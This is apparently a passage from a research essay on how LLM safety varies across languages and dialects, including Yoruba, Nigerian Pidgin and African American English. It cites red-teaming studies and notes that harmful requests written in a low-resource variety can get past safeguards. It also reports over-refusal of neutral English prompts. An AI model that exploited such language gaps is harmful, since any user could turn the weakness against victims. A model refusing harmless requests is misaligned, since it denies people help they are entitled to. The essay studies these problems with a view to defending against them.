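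A model can refuse few harmful requests and still do little harm, because it can't help much with requests it doesn't understand. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), three models never refused a harmful prompt in Yoruba. The researchers warn that low measured harm in Yoruba often reflects poor comprehension. If so, a model that learned more Yoruba without more safety training could become more dangerous at first, because it would understand more requests.

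A model's poor comprehension can also harm people with no bad intent. *TukaBench* (2026) tested harmless prompts and found no clear difference in refusals between English and African languages, but models gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers in the latter. Someone asking for urgent medical advice could be worse off with such an answer than with a refusal.

Refusals of harmless prompts can also depend on English wording. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. This favored Swahili speakers, but the same dependence could leave them less protected when a request is harmful.

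### From languages to dialects

These results make it plausible that models protect speakers of rare varieties less well, but applying them to AAE requires a large inference. AAE shares most of its vocabulary with standard English, so safety training should carry over to it much better than to Yoruba. Nigerian Pidgin, which takes most of its vocabulary from English, offers a partial check. In the red-teaming study, models that refused more also produced less harm in English and Pidgin, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.97. In Yoruba, the correlation was only −0.41. This suggests that refusal and harm are related in a variety close to English much as they are in English itself, though the study tested too few models to establish this firmly.

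The cause is also uncertain, because none of these studies compared models trained with and without a perplexity filter, and the African languages they tested have little web text to begin with. Adding text may not be enough either. Aya 101's developers deliberately included Yoruba in its training, but the model still performed poorly at comprehending the language.

If a model complies with harmful requests in one variety, anyone who can write or translate into that variety can exploit the weakness, and anyone could be a victim. The risks specific to the variety's speakers are that the model will misunderstand their requests, give them irrelevant advice or miss signs of distress. A test of the safety argument would therefore have to cover both kinds of risk. Researchers could run it in AAE and standard English on the models from the training experiment proposed earlier, after giving them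 all the same safety training.
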